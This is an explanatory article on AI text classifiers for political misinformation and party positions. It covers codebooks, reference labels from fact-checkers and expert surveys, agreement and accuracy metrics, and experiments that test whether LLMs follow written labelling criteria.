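# AI classifiers for political misinformation and party positions: how they work, where they err and how they are validated

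## What the classifiers label and how their accuracy is measured

A text classifier is a program that assigns each text to one of a fixed set of categories, as a spam filter does with email. Political scientists, fact-checkers and social media platforms use classifiers on political text because there is far more of it than people can read. Much of this work involves either finding misinformation (false or misleading statements, whether or not the speaker intended to deceive) or working out where political parties stand on an issue. Researchers increasingly use large language models (LLMs) for both tasks. These are AI models that learn from very large amounts of text and can follow written instructions, including instructions to label texts.

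Researchers usually count a classifier's labels and compare the counts between parties or years, and platforms may use the labels to choose which posts get a warning. Labelling errors can therefore distort the comparisons or put warnings on the wrong posts, so it matters exactly what the classifier labelled and what standard its labels were checked against.

### Claims, articles and sources

On April 15, 2026, President Donald Trump told an interviewer on Fox Business that "Thom Tillis is no longer a senator." Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, had announced he would not run again but had not resigned. PolitiFact, a US fact-checking organisation, rated the statement False the same day. Its article, *Thom Tillis is retiring, but he hasn't left the Senate yet* (Jacobson, 2026), cited the Senate's own list of members and a vote Tillis had cast the day before.

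A misinformation classifier should label this sentence "false", but it can't tell that from the wording. The sentence is short and calm, and the same words could become true when Tillis's term ends in January 2027. To label it correctly, a classifier needs the date of the statement and a record of who sat in the Senate on that date. Human fact-checkers also rate a statement on the information known when the speaker made it, according to *How we determine Truth-O-Meter ratings* by WRAL, a news outlet that works with PolitiFact.

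The Tillis sentence is a claim, the smallest unit that a classifier can label. *SoK* (Xiao and Mayer, 2023), a survey of 248 papers on automated misinformation detection, groups methods by the unit they label: claims, news articles, user accounts, networks of accounts, and websites. It defines a claim as having at least a subject, a predicate and an object, and an article as news writing of 100 words or more. An article can contain thirty claims, two of them false. Giving the whole article one label therefore requires a rule for how many of its claims must be false, or how central a false claim must be, for the article to count as misinformation.

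Many studies use source-level labels, which classify a text by where it was published rather than by what it says. NewsGuard, a company whose journalists rate news websites, gives each site a reliability score from 0 to 100, and researchers can apply that score to every article from the site and every post that links to it. *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2025) uses NewsGuard's scores in this way to judge the websites that AI chatbots cite. The method takes little work, since one rating covers thousands of articles, and it works tolerably for questions about sources. It produces errors when the question is about content, because an accurate weather report on a badly rated site counts as misinformation and a false story on a well rated site does not. "Three percent of posts linked to unreliable sites" is therefore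 a different finding from "three percent of posts made false claims", although summaries often treat them as the same.

### The stance of a text, the position of a party, and salience

Classifiers of party positions usually work from manifestos, the programmes that parties publish before elections. In *How Green Is Your Manifesto?*, Corti and Siraj (2026) split 41 manifestos from the 2024 European Parliament election into 23,932 sentences and had LLMs from three companies score each sentence on environmental protection and on climate change. Their position scale runs from 0, for active opposition, to 5, for a party that puts the issue at the centre of its programme. Alternative for Germany (AfD), a radical-right party, scored 1.65 on environmental protection and 0.29 on climate change. Corti and Siraj attribute this gap, the largest for any party in their data, to the AfD's readiness to talk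 about conservation and the local environment while rejecting climate policy outright.

Several quantities underlie those two numbers and are easy to confuse. Stance is whether a single sentence supports or opposes something, such as a carbon tax. Position is where a party stands on an issue, which researchers infer from many sentences or from other kinds of evidence. Salience is how much attention the party gives the issue, whichever side it takes.

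Corti and Siraj's models gave position scores only to sentences about the issue. A party's position is the average over those sentences, while the issue's salience is the average over all sentences, with off-topic ones counting as zero. Suppose 20 of the 100 sentences in a manifesto attack climate policy, each scoring 0 for position and 10 out of 10 for salience. The party's position is 0 and the salience is 2. Another party's 100-sentence manifesto has only two sentences on climate policy, both supportive, each scoring 5 for position and 10 for salience. Its position is 5 and the salience is 0.2. A simple count of climate sentences would make the hostile party look ten times as committed to climate policy.

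Across 41 manifestos, Corti and Siraj found a rank correlation between position and salience of 0.45 for environmental protection but only 0.11 for climate change (1 would mean that the two put the parties in the same order, 0 that they are unrelated). Deciding whether a sentence is about the issue is also a labelling task, and the results depended on the model. Given the same sentences and instructions, GPT-4o labelled about 4% of the sentences as on topic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 labelled 23% and Gemini 2.5 Pro labelled 25%.

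### How a classifier reaches a label

The oldest programs count words. A researcher lists terms that signal a topic or an attitude, and the program scores each text by how many of them it contains. Wordscores, which Michael Laver, Kenneth Benoit and John Garry published in 2003, derives its word scores from documents whose positions are already known. A word that is common in left-wing manifestos and rare in right-wing ones gets a left-wing score, and a new manifesto gets the average score of its words. Wordfish, from 2008, doesn't need documents with known positions and estimates positions from differences in word frequency alone. All of these methods ignore word order, so they score "we will not cut emissions" and "we will cut emissions" almost the same.

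The next generation of classifiers learned from examples. People label thousands of texts by hand, and an algorithm works out which features go with which label. Xiao and Mayer list the usual algorithms, which include support vector machines, random forests and neural networks that process words in sequence. Besides words, the features can include who posted the text and how it spread. A model of this kind learns whatever separates the labelled groups in its training data, which may be tone or topic and have little to do with truth. Some researchers hold that false texts have recognizable traits, such as emotional language and a narrower vocabulary. Others doubt that anyone can judge truth from wording, and the Tillis sentence illustrates their point.

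From about 2018, researchers could start with a language model such as BERT or RoBERTa, which had already learned about language by filling in missing words across a large body of text. They then trained it further on labelled examples of their own task, a step known as fine-tuning. This usually took fewer examples than training a model from scratch. Fine-tuned models were still competitive in 2024. *Codebook LLMs* (Halterman and Keith, 2024) cites a comparison from that year, covering 25 benchmarks, in which LLMs working from instructions alone rarely beat a carefully tuned RoBERTa.

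Most new work gives an LLM a codebook, which defines the categories and how to apply them. Social scientists have long written codebooks for human coders, and Halterman and Keith rewrote three of them to suit both people and machines. Each category has a label, a one-sentence definition, clarifications of what to include and exclude, and an example of each, with the reason. In their codebook for political violence in Pakistan, a riot is a violent clash between sizeable groups, or a crowd that turns violent, but a fight between students and police counts as a violent political demonstration. The prompt contains the whole codebook, then a news report, then a reminder to answer with the name of one label. One report described schoolboys who demanded the release of a detained student and ended up in a scuffle with paramilitary Rangers. Mistral-7B labelled it a violent political demonstration,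 and a short program matched that answer against the list of valid labels.

Researchers call labelling zero-shot when the prompt contains no labelled examples. DeVerna and colleagues used zero-shot labelling with a much shorter codebook, which defined each of PolitiFact's six ratings in one sentence and added a seventh option, "not enough information". Corti and Siraj also required a short quotation from the sentence for every score, so that a person could check what had prompted it. Some researchers still fine-tune models. Halterman and Keith trained LLMs further on texts that human coders had labelled and improved performance by up to 55%, though the models were small enough to fit on one consumer graphics card.

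Published tests lag behind model releases. Even Corti and Siraj, writing in November 2026, used models from 2024 and 2025 that their makers have since replaced.

### Where the reference labels come from

Scoring a classifier requires reference labels to compare its output with. For political misinformation and party positions, these labels come mostly from fact-checkers, the Manifesto Project and surveys of experts.

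PolitiFact's verdicts are the most common labels for political claims in English. Its scale runs from True through Mostly True, Half True, Mostly False and False to Pants on Fire, which is for statements that are both inaccurate and ridiculous. According to PolitiFact's *How the Truth-O-Meter works*, writers and editors consult original documents, interview impartial experts and then deliberate over the rating. DeVerna and colleagues collected 24,611 of these verdicts, from the site's launch in 2007 to October 2024. Xiao and Mayer found that about half of the papers on claims relied on PolitiFact or on LIAR, a 2017 set of political statements. Other collections use different scales, such as FEVER's "supported", "refuted" and "not enough information". Researchers who want to reduce PolitiFact's six ratings to true and false have to decide how to classify Half True.

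Fact-checkers' verdicts call for caution because fact-checkers may disagree with each other and because they choose which statements to check. PolitiFact cannot check everything, and in a statement that Ballotpedia reproduces it explains that "we select the most newsworthy and significant ones." The scorecard on PolitiFact's *2026 Midterms* page lists 96 checks, of which 4 were rated True and 44 False or Pants on Fire. These figures describe the statements journalists chose to check and are not a sound estimate of how often candidates tell the truth. Similarly, a classifier's accuracy on such claims does not show how well it would do on ordinary ones.

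The Manifesto Project covers parties in 67 countries. Its trained coders split each manifesto into quasi-sentences, which each make one point, and assign each one to a category in a fixed scheme. They then report the percentage of the manifesto in each category. Attia and Chudziak (2026) emphasise in *Knowing Which, Not How Much* that this percentage measures salience, not stance. Researchers still derive positions from the data by combining categories that have a built-in direction, such as "Welfare State Expansion", into scales. The category names can mislead. Attia and Chudziak point to "Economic Goals", which coders use only for general economic statements that fit nowhere more specific, so a party with a detailed economic programme scores low on it.

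Expert surveys rate parties directly instead of coding their texts. The Chapel Hill Expert Survey, the standard source for European parties, asks specialists on each country to place its parties on policy scales, most recently in 2024. The specialists draw on everything they know about a party, including what it did in office, so a classifier could classify a manifesto correctly and still disagree with the survey. On the survey's environmental scale, 0 is the greenest score and 10 the least green, so Corti and Siraj had to convert each expert score x to (10 − x)/2 before comparing it with their own. Only 25 of their 41 manifestos had a direct counterpart in the survey. The others came from joint lists, Europe-wide party families and parties that the survey does not cover.

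### Agreement between coders

People produce the reference labels, so researchers first check whether different people, working separately from the same codebook, give the same text the same label. The obvious measure is the percentage of texts on which they agree, but it overstates their reliability when one category is much more common than the others. Two people who label almost everything "not misinformation" will agree almost all the time, even if they don't read the posts.

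Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, defines it as

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

where Dₒ is the disagreement that the coders actually showed and Dₑ is the disagreement to expect if chance had handed out the labels. Perfect agreement gives 1, and agreement no better than chance gives 0.

In his worked example, two coders, Meg and Owen, each label ten items 0 or 1. They disagree on four, so Dₒ is 0.4. Between them they used the label 0 fourteen times and the label 1 six times. Two labels drawn at random from these twenty, without replacement, would differ with probability 2 × 14 × 6 / (20 × 19), or about 0.442. Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.4/0.442, which is 0.095. The coders agreed on 60 percent of the items, but this is barely better than chance, and they agreed on a 1 only once.

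Alpha also handles more than two coders, missing data and ordered scales. Ordered scales are useful for truth ratings, where a coder who writes False instead of Pants on Fire has made a smaller mistake than one who writes True. In another of Krippendorff's examples, with four coders, alpha is 0.743 if the categories are treated as unordered and 0.815 if they are treated as ranks, because most of the disagreements were between neighbouring categories. By convention, social scientists rely on data with an alpha of at least 0.8 and draw only tentative conclusions between 0.667 and 0.8. A high alpha does not make the labels right, because two coders who misread the codebook in the same way will score 1.

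### Accuracy, precision, recall and F1

Suppose a researcher has 10,000 posts, of which 200 are misinformation. The share of texts that truly belong to a category is its prevalence, so here the prevalence is 2%. A classifier finds 90% of the misinformation, and it wrongly flags 5% of the other posts. Sorting the posts by their true category and by the label they received gives a table known as a confusion matrix:

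| | Flagged as misinformation | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Other posts | 490 | 9,310 | 9,800 |
| Total | 670 | 9,330 | 10,000 |

Accuracy is the share of all posts that the classifier labeled correctly, here 180 plus 9,310 out of 10,000, or 95%. Recall is the share of misinformation posts that it flagged, 180 out of 200, or 90%. Precision is the share of flagged posts that are misinformation, 180 out of 670, or 27%. A researcher who counted the flags would report that 6.7% of the posts were misinformation, more than three times the true figure of 2%.

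F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall: 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two, so a classifier needs both to be high to get a good F1. F1 is 0.41 for the misinformation category and 0.97 for the other posts, where precision and recall are both high. Macro F1 is the plain average of these two scores, 0.69. Weighted F1 counts each category in proportion to its size, and it is 0.96 because 98% of the posts are in the category with the higher score.

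The choice between them can reverse a verdict. Compare the classifier with a program that never flags anything:

| | Classifier | Program that flags nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 95% | 98% |
| Recall for misinformation | 90% | 0% |
| Weighted F1 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Macro F1 | 0.69 | 0.49 |

On accuracy and on weighted F1 the useless program wins.

DeVerna and colleagues tested whether models would answer "not enough information" when the search system had failed to supply the relevant fact-check. Because the search failed for only about 3% of claims, the models scored high accuracy by giving a verdict nearly every time, but their precision and recall for the "not enough information" answer were low. Macro and weighted F1 hardly differed on the six truth ratings, which each had between 639 and 1,931 claims.

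Scores for individual labels can show patterns that an average hides. Without search or supporting documents, Llama 3.2 3B, the smallest model in that study, had a precision of 1.00 and a recall of 0.00 for the label True, so it used the label on a handful of claims at most and happened to be right. For Mostly False, its recall was 0.78 and its precision 0.17, which implies that it gave that label to about seven claims in ten.

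Precision also depends on how common misinformation is in the posts being classified. If the same classifier, with 90% recall and a 5% rate of false flags, is tested on 10,000 posts of which half are misinformation, it makes 4,500 correct flags and 250 false ones, a precision of 95%. Researchers often build balanced test sets like this because rare categories are expensive to collect, but on a platform where misinformation is 2% of posts, precision will be much lower than they report.

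The number of flagged posts is also a misleading measure of change. The share of posts that a classifier flags equals recall × prevalence plus the rate of false flags × (1 − prevalence). If misinformation fell by half, from 2% to 1% of posts, the flagged share would drop only from 6.7% to 5.9%, because most flagged posts were not misinformation. If the rate of false flags differs between two parties' posts, comparing their flagged shares is misleading too.

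## Why written criteria matter and why misinformation is hard to define

Accuracy, precision and recall compare a classifier's labels with reference labels. They don't measure whether the reference labels capture what a researcher wants to know, which depends on how the researcher defined the categories.

The standard account of this problem in political science, Adcock and Collier's *Measurement Validity* (2001), distinguishes four levels between an idea and the data. The first is the background concept, everything people mean by a word such as "democracy" or "protest". A researcher chooses among those meanings and writes an explicit definition, the systematized concept, then turns it into rules for scoring cases. Applying the rules produces the scores. When the cases are texts, the rules are the codebook and the scores are the labels. Odd labels can also lead researchers to go back and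 rewrite the rules or the definition.

On this account, a measurement is valid when its scores capture the ideas in the written definition. The background concept can't be the standard, because a word can have several meanings and the answer would depend on which one was used. Researchers often call the concept they want to measure the "construct", and many problems with automated labelling start when nobody has written it down.

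### Four definitions of a protest

"Protest" seems to need no definition. Halterman and Keith (2025), in *What is a protest anyway?*, compared the codebooks of four projects that record protests from text. The Crowd Counting Consortium covers the United States, and ACLED is a widely used hand-coded dataset on conflict and protest. CAMEO is a scheme for coding political events, and several machine-coded datasets use it. ACE is a programme for extracting information from text automatically. Some of the differences are:

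| | Crowd Counting Consortium | CAMEO | ACLED | ACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rally in favour of a policy | Counted, as a "rally" | Coded as diplomatic cooperation | Excluded | Not mentioned |
| Violence by protesters | Included | Included, as a type of protest | Excluded | Riots included |
| Minimum size | None | None | Three people | "A large number" |
| Labour strikes | Not coded | Included | Excluded | Included |

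The Crowd Counting Consortium counts a crowd that gathers to cheer a president's policy, but CAMEO does not count it as a protest. CAMEO would code a report of angry young people smashing shop windows as a protest, but ACLED would not. Neither CAMEO nor ACLED is mistaken. ACLED's definition suits a study of whether peaceful protest encourages other people to speak out, and CAMEO's would suit a study of unrest in general.

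A researcher who asks an LLM only "Is this a protest?" has therefore not chosen any of these definitions, and the model applies whatever notion of protest it picked up in training. Halterman and Keith argue that LLMs make this mistake easier than it used to be. Human coders ask during a pilot round whether strikes count or how many people must be present, so the researcher has to decide. CAMEO took about six months to develop, with three to six people involved at various times. An LLM returns a plausible label for every text without asking such questions, which Halterman and Keith call "silent failure".

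Halterman and Keith found published studies, including their own, that asked models to apply labels without defining them. In a 2021 study of communal violence in India, they and two colleagues had a model decide whether police had failed to intervene, but did not define "intervention". The 2024 comparison of LLMs with RoBERTa on 25 benchmarks mostly left category definitions out of the prompts. Its results therefore show how well the models guessed what the people who coded the data meant by each label name. Experiments have separately tested whether models follow definitions when given them.

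### Criteria that a classifier can apply

A written criterion can still work poorly for automatic labelling if the text doesn't contain enough information to apply it. ACLED's minimum of three participants is precise, but a report that "residents protested outside the town hall" gives no number, so the coder or model needs an instruction for that case.

If each text gets one label, the categories must not overlap. The codebook for political violence in Pakistan has a category for assassinations and another for assassinations by drone. A model that sees only the definition of the general category might well put a drone strike in it, which is one reason Halterman and Keith, in *Codebook LLMs*, gave their models every category at once. A codebook also needs a rule for texts that fit none of the specific categories. CAMEO, for example, has a category for political dissent "not otherwise specified".

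As a practical test of whether a codebook is complete, Halterman and Keith (2025) propose checking that two experts agree almost perfectly when they have only the codebook and do not confer. They add that a codebook should cover every feature that specialists consider relevant to the category and that might affect the results.

"The text supports higher taxes" can meet all of these conditions. The codebook has to specify whether a new tax on companies alone counts, how to label a proposal that raises one tax and cuts another, and whether a journalist who quotes a supporter is expressing support, but all of this can be decided before labelling starts. A category for texts that mention taxes without taking a side covers most of the remaining cases. Coders need only the text itself to choose a label.

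"The text is misinformation" does not work as a criterion because the evidence lies outside the text, as with the claim about Thom Tillis. The evidence can also change. *Addressing contingency in algorithmic (mis)information classification* (Domínguez Hernández, Owen and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of the claim that COVID-19 came from a laboratory in Wuhan. Western media widely dismissed it as a conspiracy theory for most of 2020. In early 2021, after growing calls to take the claim seriously, fact-checkers and the media quickly changed their account. During the controversy, Facebook's automatic system labelled an article critical of the World Health Organization as misinformation, and the company corrected the label after the outlet complained. A classifier trained on verdicts from 2020 would keep repeating them after fact-checkers had changed their account.

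Statements that leave out context are even harder to classify. A minister might correctly say that unemployment fell by two points in her first year without mentioning that it had been falling at the same rate for a decade. To call the statement misleading, a coder must know the earlier figures and judge that listeners needed them. Two careful coders with the same figures could disagree about that. Intent is also hard to determine, because the same false sentence can be a lie from one speaker and an honest mistake from another, and the wording seldom shows which.

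Researchers can make misinformation easier to classify by splitting the task into separate questions. Deciding whether a text makes a checkable factual claim mostly requires reading the text. Deciding whether a supplied document contradicts the claim is also a reading task, provided that somebody has found the right document. Context and intent cannot be judged by reading alone.

### What experts and datasets count as misinformation

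Experts don't share a definition of misinformation that a codebook could copy. Altay and colleagues (2023), in *A survey of expert views on misinformation*, questioned 150 academic experts between December 2022 and January 2023. The most popular definition, "false and misleading information", was chosen by 43% of them. Another 30% chose the same definition with the added condition that people spread the information unintentionally. Including less popular options, about 40% of the experts preferred a definition that requires the absence of intent. That share was 57% among researchers who use qualitative methods and 30% among those who use quantitative methods.

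There was broad agreement on some kinds of content. Large majorities counted pseudoscience (85%) and conspiracy theories (79%) as misinformation, and 77% rejected the idea that satire is. The experts divided over political material, and the division followed their disciplines. The table gives the percentage in each group who regarded the content as misinformation:

| | Psychologists | Social scientists | Political scientists |
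|---|---|---|---|
| Propaganda | 72% | 51% | 36% |
| Hyperpartisan headlines | 64% | 49% | 23% |
| Clickbait headlines | 54% | 57% | 22% |

Some of this may be disagreement about words, as Altay and colleagues point out, because the survey did not define "hyperpartisan" and psychologists may have pictured worse examples. That would still be a problem for anyone building a classifier, because two research teams who each write "label hyperpartisan misinformation" in a prompt may mean different things by it.

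Researchers train and test classifiers on collections of labelled texts that differ in the same way. *Yesterday's News* (Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova, 2024) surveyed more than two dozen of these collections and found that their definitions agree on basic properties but differ on which forms to include, especially satire and propaganda. FakeNewsCorpus leaves satire out. The paper's own dataset counts satire sites as unreliable publishers, contrary to the view of most of Altay's experts, although satire makes up less than 2% of the dataset's articles in any year. PHEME, a set of posts about news events, separates verified stories from unverified rumours, which may turn out to be true.

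Definitions of misinformation can contradict each other on intent. According to Verhoeven and colleagues, most require that the author meant to deceive, but two fifths of Altay's experts chose the opposite condition, that the author did not mean to deceive. A politician's deliberate lie would count as misinformation under the first condition but not under the second, where many scholars would call it disinformation.

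These choices can change a finding more than the choice of model does. In *Higher Ground?*, Bozarth, Saraf and Budak (2020) measured fake news in tweets about Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump during the 2016 election, using each pairing of five expert lists of fake-news sites with three lists of mainstream ones. The amount of fake news varied greatly with the lists, from 2% to 40% according to Xiao and Mayer. Trends over time were moderately consistent across lists, so the choice of lists matters less when studying whether fake news was rising than when studying how much there was.

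A narrow definition can make misinformation look very rare. A *Science* feature republished by the Pulitzer Center describes a 2020 estimate that plainly false stories presented as news made up 0.15% of Americans' daily media diet. The figure would be higher if the definition also covered misleading stories in ordinary newspapers.

### Verdicts on claims and ratings of sources

A major choice is whether to judge claims or sources. Törnberg and Chueri (2025), in *When Do Parties Lie?*, used source-level labels to compare parties across 26 countries. They extracted 18 million links from 32 million tweets that 8,198 members of parliament posted between 2017 and 2022. Most led to Twitter itself. After removing these and links to other social platforms, they had 2.9 million links, of which they could match 582,148 to rated outlets. The ratings came from Media Bias/Fact Check, a website whose volunteers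 assess news outlets, and from Wikipedia's list of fake news sites.

Each link received a score for its outlet's factuality, from 0 ("very low") to 1 ("very high") in steps of 0.25. A party's score was the average of its links' scores. Among the 177 parties with at least 100 links, the combination of populism and a right-wing position was associated with low scores, but neither was on its own. Radical-right parties had the lowest predicted scores, significantly lower than those of every other party family except conservative and single-issue parties.

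Source ratings make a comparison of that size possible. Using claim-level verdicts instead would mean finding the factual claims in 32 million tweets, in many languages, and checking each one, because fact-checkers have published verdicts on only a small fraction of them. Another advantage of source ratings, according to Verhoeven and colleagues, is that they cover the full output of many publishers, including the opinion and speculation that fill much of the news, whereas collections of fact-checked claims consist mainly of popular, checkable falsehoods.

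However, the score misses false statements that members of parliament post without a link, as well as links to unrated outlets. About four in five of the links to sites outside social media were excluded because they had no rating. Verhoeven and colleagues, who used the same rating website, warn that its perspective is centred on the United States, which matters in a comparison of 26 countries. Törnberg and Chueri allowed for differences in the average score between countries, but this would not correct the scores if the website rated one party's favourite outlets and overlooked another's.

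Averaging also hides how a party's links are spread across outlets. A party that links only to "medium" outlets scores 0.5, and so does a party that sends half its links to the best outlets and half to the worst, although the second party's followers have seen many more false stories.

Törnberg and Chueri checked the ratings by drawing 50 articles from each of the five levels and having a coder who did not know the outlets' ratings judge how factual each article was. Most of the articles from low-rated outlets contained misinformation or misleading information, while those from high-rated outlets tended to be accurate. This is good support for using the score as a rough guide to the reliability of a party's links. It gives less support to the paper's title, because the score does not identify lies. Törnberg and Chueri say that nobody can know whether politicians believe what they share, and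 they list the missing message text among the study's limits. It is safe to conclude that radical-right parties link to less reliable outlets. They may well make more false claims too, but testing that would require verdicts on individual claims.

### When a precise rule measures the wrong thing

Source-level labels also show a risk in demanding precise criteria, which is that people may choose criteria because they are easy to apply. A codebook could define misinformation as any post that links to a site on a fixed list. Two coders would agree on every post, giving a Krippendorff's alpha of 1, and a short program could do the same work. But the rule would miss every lie posted without a link.

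A vague criterion doesn't avoid this danger. Adcock and Collier distinguish two disputes that people often confuse. Suppose an index gives Mexico 5 out of 10 for democracy in the years before 2000, when the long-dominant party lost the presidency. One critic may think the index's makers misapplied their own definition, which is a dispute about measurement. Another may accept the scoring but object that the definition leaves out something essential, such as social equality, which is a dispute about the concept. Nobody can tell which complaint applies until the definition is written down.

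The same holds for a classifier. If a prompt only asks whether a post is misinformation, a reader who disagrees with the labels can't tell whether the model made mistakes or applied a different definition. A reader of the link rule can see that it ignores lies posted without links. A precise rule can still be wrong, but readers can criticize it, and the researcher can test it against a careful reading of a sample, as Törnberg and Chueri did.

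This reply works best where a complete codebook would settle the correct label for every text. Halterman and Keith limit their argument to such tasks and exclude categories that are subjective or truly ambiguous. "Misleading by omission" may be one of those. Coders who disagree about the minister's unemployment figures may understand the codebook but differ over what a fair summary requires. Another rule would make them agree only by deciding that question for them, so a researcher should at least report how often they disagreed before the rule was added.

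### Why later correction cannot repair a definition

Researchers sometimes hope to correct for bad labels afterwards. They have people label a small sample, use it to estimate the model's errors, and remove the effect of those errors from the statistical analysis that uses the labels. Halterman and Keith used a simulation to test whether this correction can make up for an incomplete definition.

In the simulation, a researcher wanted to know how peaceful protests affect a political outcome, such as the vote against a government, and had 10,000 artificial cases. A peaceful protest had an effect of +1 and a violent event had an effect of −5. A complete codebook excluded violence by protesters, and an incomplete one did not mention it. Simulated experts labelled 1,000 cases and followed whichever codebook they had without error. A simulated LLM labelled all 10,000 with random errors.

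With the complete codebook, the corrected estimates centred on the true effect over 250 runs, and they varied less when the LLM was more accurate. The estimates made with the incomplete codebook stayed wrong even as the LLM's error rate approached zero.

In the simulation, about 14.4% of the cases are peaceful protests and 5% are violent events. Under the incomplete codebook both groups get the label "protest", so the average effect of a "protest" is (14.4 × 1 + 5 × (−5)) / 19.4, or about −0.5. The researcher would report that protests lower the vote against the government, even though peaceful protests raise it.

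Correction fails here because it relies on comparing the LLM's labels with the experts'. The LLM and the experts follow the same incomplete codebook and both label a riot as a protest, so the comparison finds no error to correct. The researcher has to complete the definition and have the experts label their sample again. This need not take much time or money. In Halterman and Keith's illustration of good practice, a researcher spends two weeks on the definition, a day labelling the sample and $10 on the LLM.

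Halterman and Keith chose the simulation's numbers, including the very large effect of violence, so it shows that the problem can reverse a finding but not how often it does. Leaving a feature out of a codebook does this kind of harm only when the feature is related to the outcome under study. Satire could be such a feature in research on misinformation. If a codebook does not mention satire and one party's supporters share much more of it than another's, the first party's supporters will appear to spread more misinformation. Experts following that codebook would also label the satirical posts as misinformation, so the correction would not remove the gap between the parties.

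## Experiments that change the criteria and watch the labels

A complete codebook is useful only if the classifier applies it. To test whether it does, researchers keep the texts the same, change the criteria in the prompt and compare the labels. These experiments examine whether clearer criteria make an LLM's labels more accurate, and whether the LLM follows the criteria or mostly relies on the category names.

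### Whether clearer criteria improve the labels

Political event coding is a demanding test because its rules are hard to guess from the names of the categories. A model reads a news report with two parties marked and labels what one did to the other. *When Better Codebooks Are Not Enough* (He, Brandt and colleagues, 2026) uses PLOVER, a scheme based on CAMEO with 15 categories such as "threaten", "protest" and "aid". If an Algerian activist announces a hunger strike against the security forces, the correct label is "threaten". If he goes on the strike, it is "protest", and if he ends it after negotiations, it is "yield".

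He and colleagues gave 1,033 examples to four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts, whose count is a rough measure of a model's size). The mean macro F1 was 0.457 when the prompt contained only the names of the categories, 0.574 when it added short definitions, and 0.633 when it also added worked examples and rules for borderline cases. One of these rules labels a promise of aid "agree" and a delivery of aid "aid". The gain was smaller when the researchers scored only whether a model had told cooperation from conflict, with 0.893 for names alone and 0.914 for the fullest codebook.

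Short definitions helped all four models. Adding examples and borderline rules produced a smaller further gain, between 0.031 and 0.082, which was barely distinguishable from zero for Qwen2.5. The researchers added the examples and rules together, so it is unclear which of them helped.

ZSP Tree, an event-coding system from 2024, scored 0.824 on the same data, higher than any of these prompts. It measures how well a report supports statements such as "the source protested against the target" and then applies a hand-written decision tree, which separates actions that have happened from those that someone has only announced. When Indonesian students said they would hold mass demonstrations to demand reforms, the tree reached the correct label, "threaten", while a simpler version that compared the report with the category names alone chose "request". Experts had to build the tree for this one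 scheme, but the result suggests that small models do better when a program breaks the criteria into steps than when they apply the whole codebook at once.

In *Codebook LLMs*, Halterman and Keith compared three original codebooks with versions they had rewritten to improve the layout. With the new layout, Mistral-7B's weighted F1 rose from 0.44 to 0.53 on political violence in Pakistan and from 0.51 to 0.65 on protests in the United States. On party manifestos, the layout made no real difference, and the two models they tested scored between 0.14 and 0.21 with either version.

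Mistral-7B did poorly on the manifesto codebook, which has 142 categories, partly because it often failed to return a usable answer. In a sample of 62 of its answers, 45% broke the instructions, for instance by giving two labels or inventing one. *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?* (Mishra, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) later used the same model on the same corpus but reduced the scheme to 49 categories and showed the model only the 30 entries most similar to each sentence. Weighted F1 was then about 0.40. The two set-ups differ in other ways too, but a long list of categories seems to be a separate problem from how well each category is defined.

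Mishra and colleagues also measured what the written criteria added on all three datasets, with Mistral-7B and with the much larger Llama-3.3-70B, a 2024 model with 70 billion parameters. The table gives weighted F1 on held-out texts:

| | Names only | Full codebook entries |
|---|---|---|
| Protests, Mistral-7B | 0.665 | 0.658 |
| Protests, Llama-3.3-70B | 0.664 | 0.652 |
| Political violence, Mistral-7B | 0.449 | 0.548 |
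| Political violence, Llama-3.3-70B | 0.591 | 0.704 |
| Manifestos, Mistral-7B | 0.394 | 0.404 |
| Manifestos, Llama-3.3-70B | 0.443 | 0.485 |

The codebook helped a great deal with political violence, where the categories separate kinds of attacker and target. It did not help with protests, where a model can infer most of what it needs from names such as "rally" and "march". Clearer criteria therefore improve labels when the category names leave out much of the definition.

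A model can do worse with part of a codebook than with only the label names. When Halterman and Keith removed parts of the political violence codebook one after another, Mistral-7B scored 0.53 with the full codebook, 0.29 with only the label names, and 0.20 with the names and their one-sentence definitions. They tested only one model on one codebook, and the four models that He and colleagues tested did better with short definitions than without. Still, a researcher can't assume that adding a definition will help.

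### Whether the model follows the criteria or the names

The drop from 0.29 to 0.20 made Halterman and Keith suspect that the model was not using the definitions properly. They had designed seven tests for this, most of which need no reference labels. The easiest tests check whether a model returns only valid labels, whether it can name the category when given a definition copied from the codebook, and whether it labels the codebook's examples correctly. Three of their four models did well on these. The fourth, OLMo-7B, did so badly that they excluded it.

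A harder test uses a deliberately silly rule. The researchers add a note to a category: "This category does not apply if the document discusses an elephant." They also add a sentence to a text saying that "we also support elephants". Each text then appears in four combinations, and the model should reject its usual label in only one of them:

| | Codebook without the elephant rule | Codebook with the elephant rule |
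|---|---|---|
| Text without elephants | Keep the label | Keep the label |
| Text with elephants | Keep the label | Reject the label |

A model that ignores the rule still gets three of the four right, so a text counts as a pass only if all four answers are correct. No model could have learned this rule in training, so a pass has to come from reading the codebook. Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B both did poorly. Although the rule is silly, the result is relevant to real codebooks, which are full of exclusions. The manifesto codebook, for example, excludes education from its category for expanding welfare, but Mistral-7B answered "welfare positive (or education positive)" for a sentence in favour of more education funding.

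The order of the codebook entries also affects the labels, though it carries no information. He and colleagues reversed the order in their fullest codebook and reran 312 reports. On average, 21.2% of the predictions changed, or about 66 reports, but accuracy barely moved, from 0.619 to 0.625. The models made about as many mistakes as before, but on different reports. Checking only accuracy would miss this change, which could make a list of all the threats made by one government look quite different. He and colleagues suggest that future systems send cases that fail checks like this one to people.

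The most direct tests change the category names. The generic-label test replaces names such as "protest" with codes such as "label 1" and keeps the definitions the same. The swapped-label test gives every definition the name of a different category, so a model that follows the codebook must use familiar words in unfamiliar senses. Halterman and Keith found that their models did worse on both tests than with the original names.

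In the event-coding experiment, the fullest codebook produced a weighted F1 of 0.519 with generic labels but 0.081 with swapped ones. One report read "North Korea threatened to shell the Christmas tree." The swapped codebook attached the name "aid" to the definition of a threat, so the correct answer was "aid", but a model answered "threaten". He and colleagues acknowledge that they changed the names of the entries but not the instructions above them, which still used the old names, so some models may have been following conflicting guidance rather than the ordinary meaning of the words.

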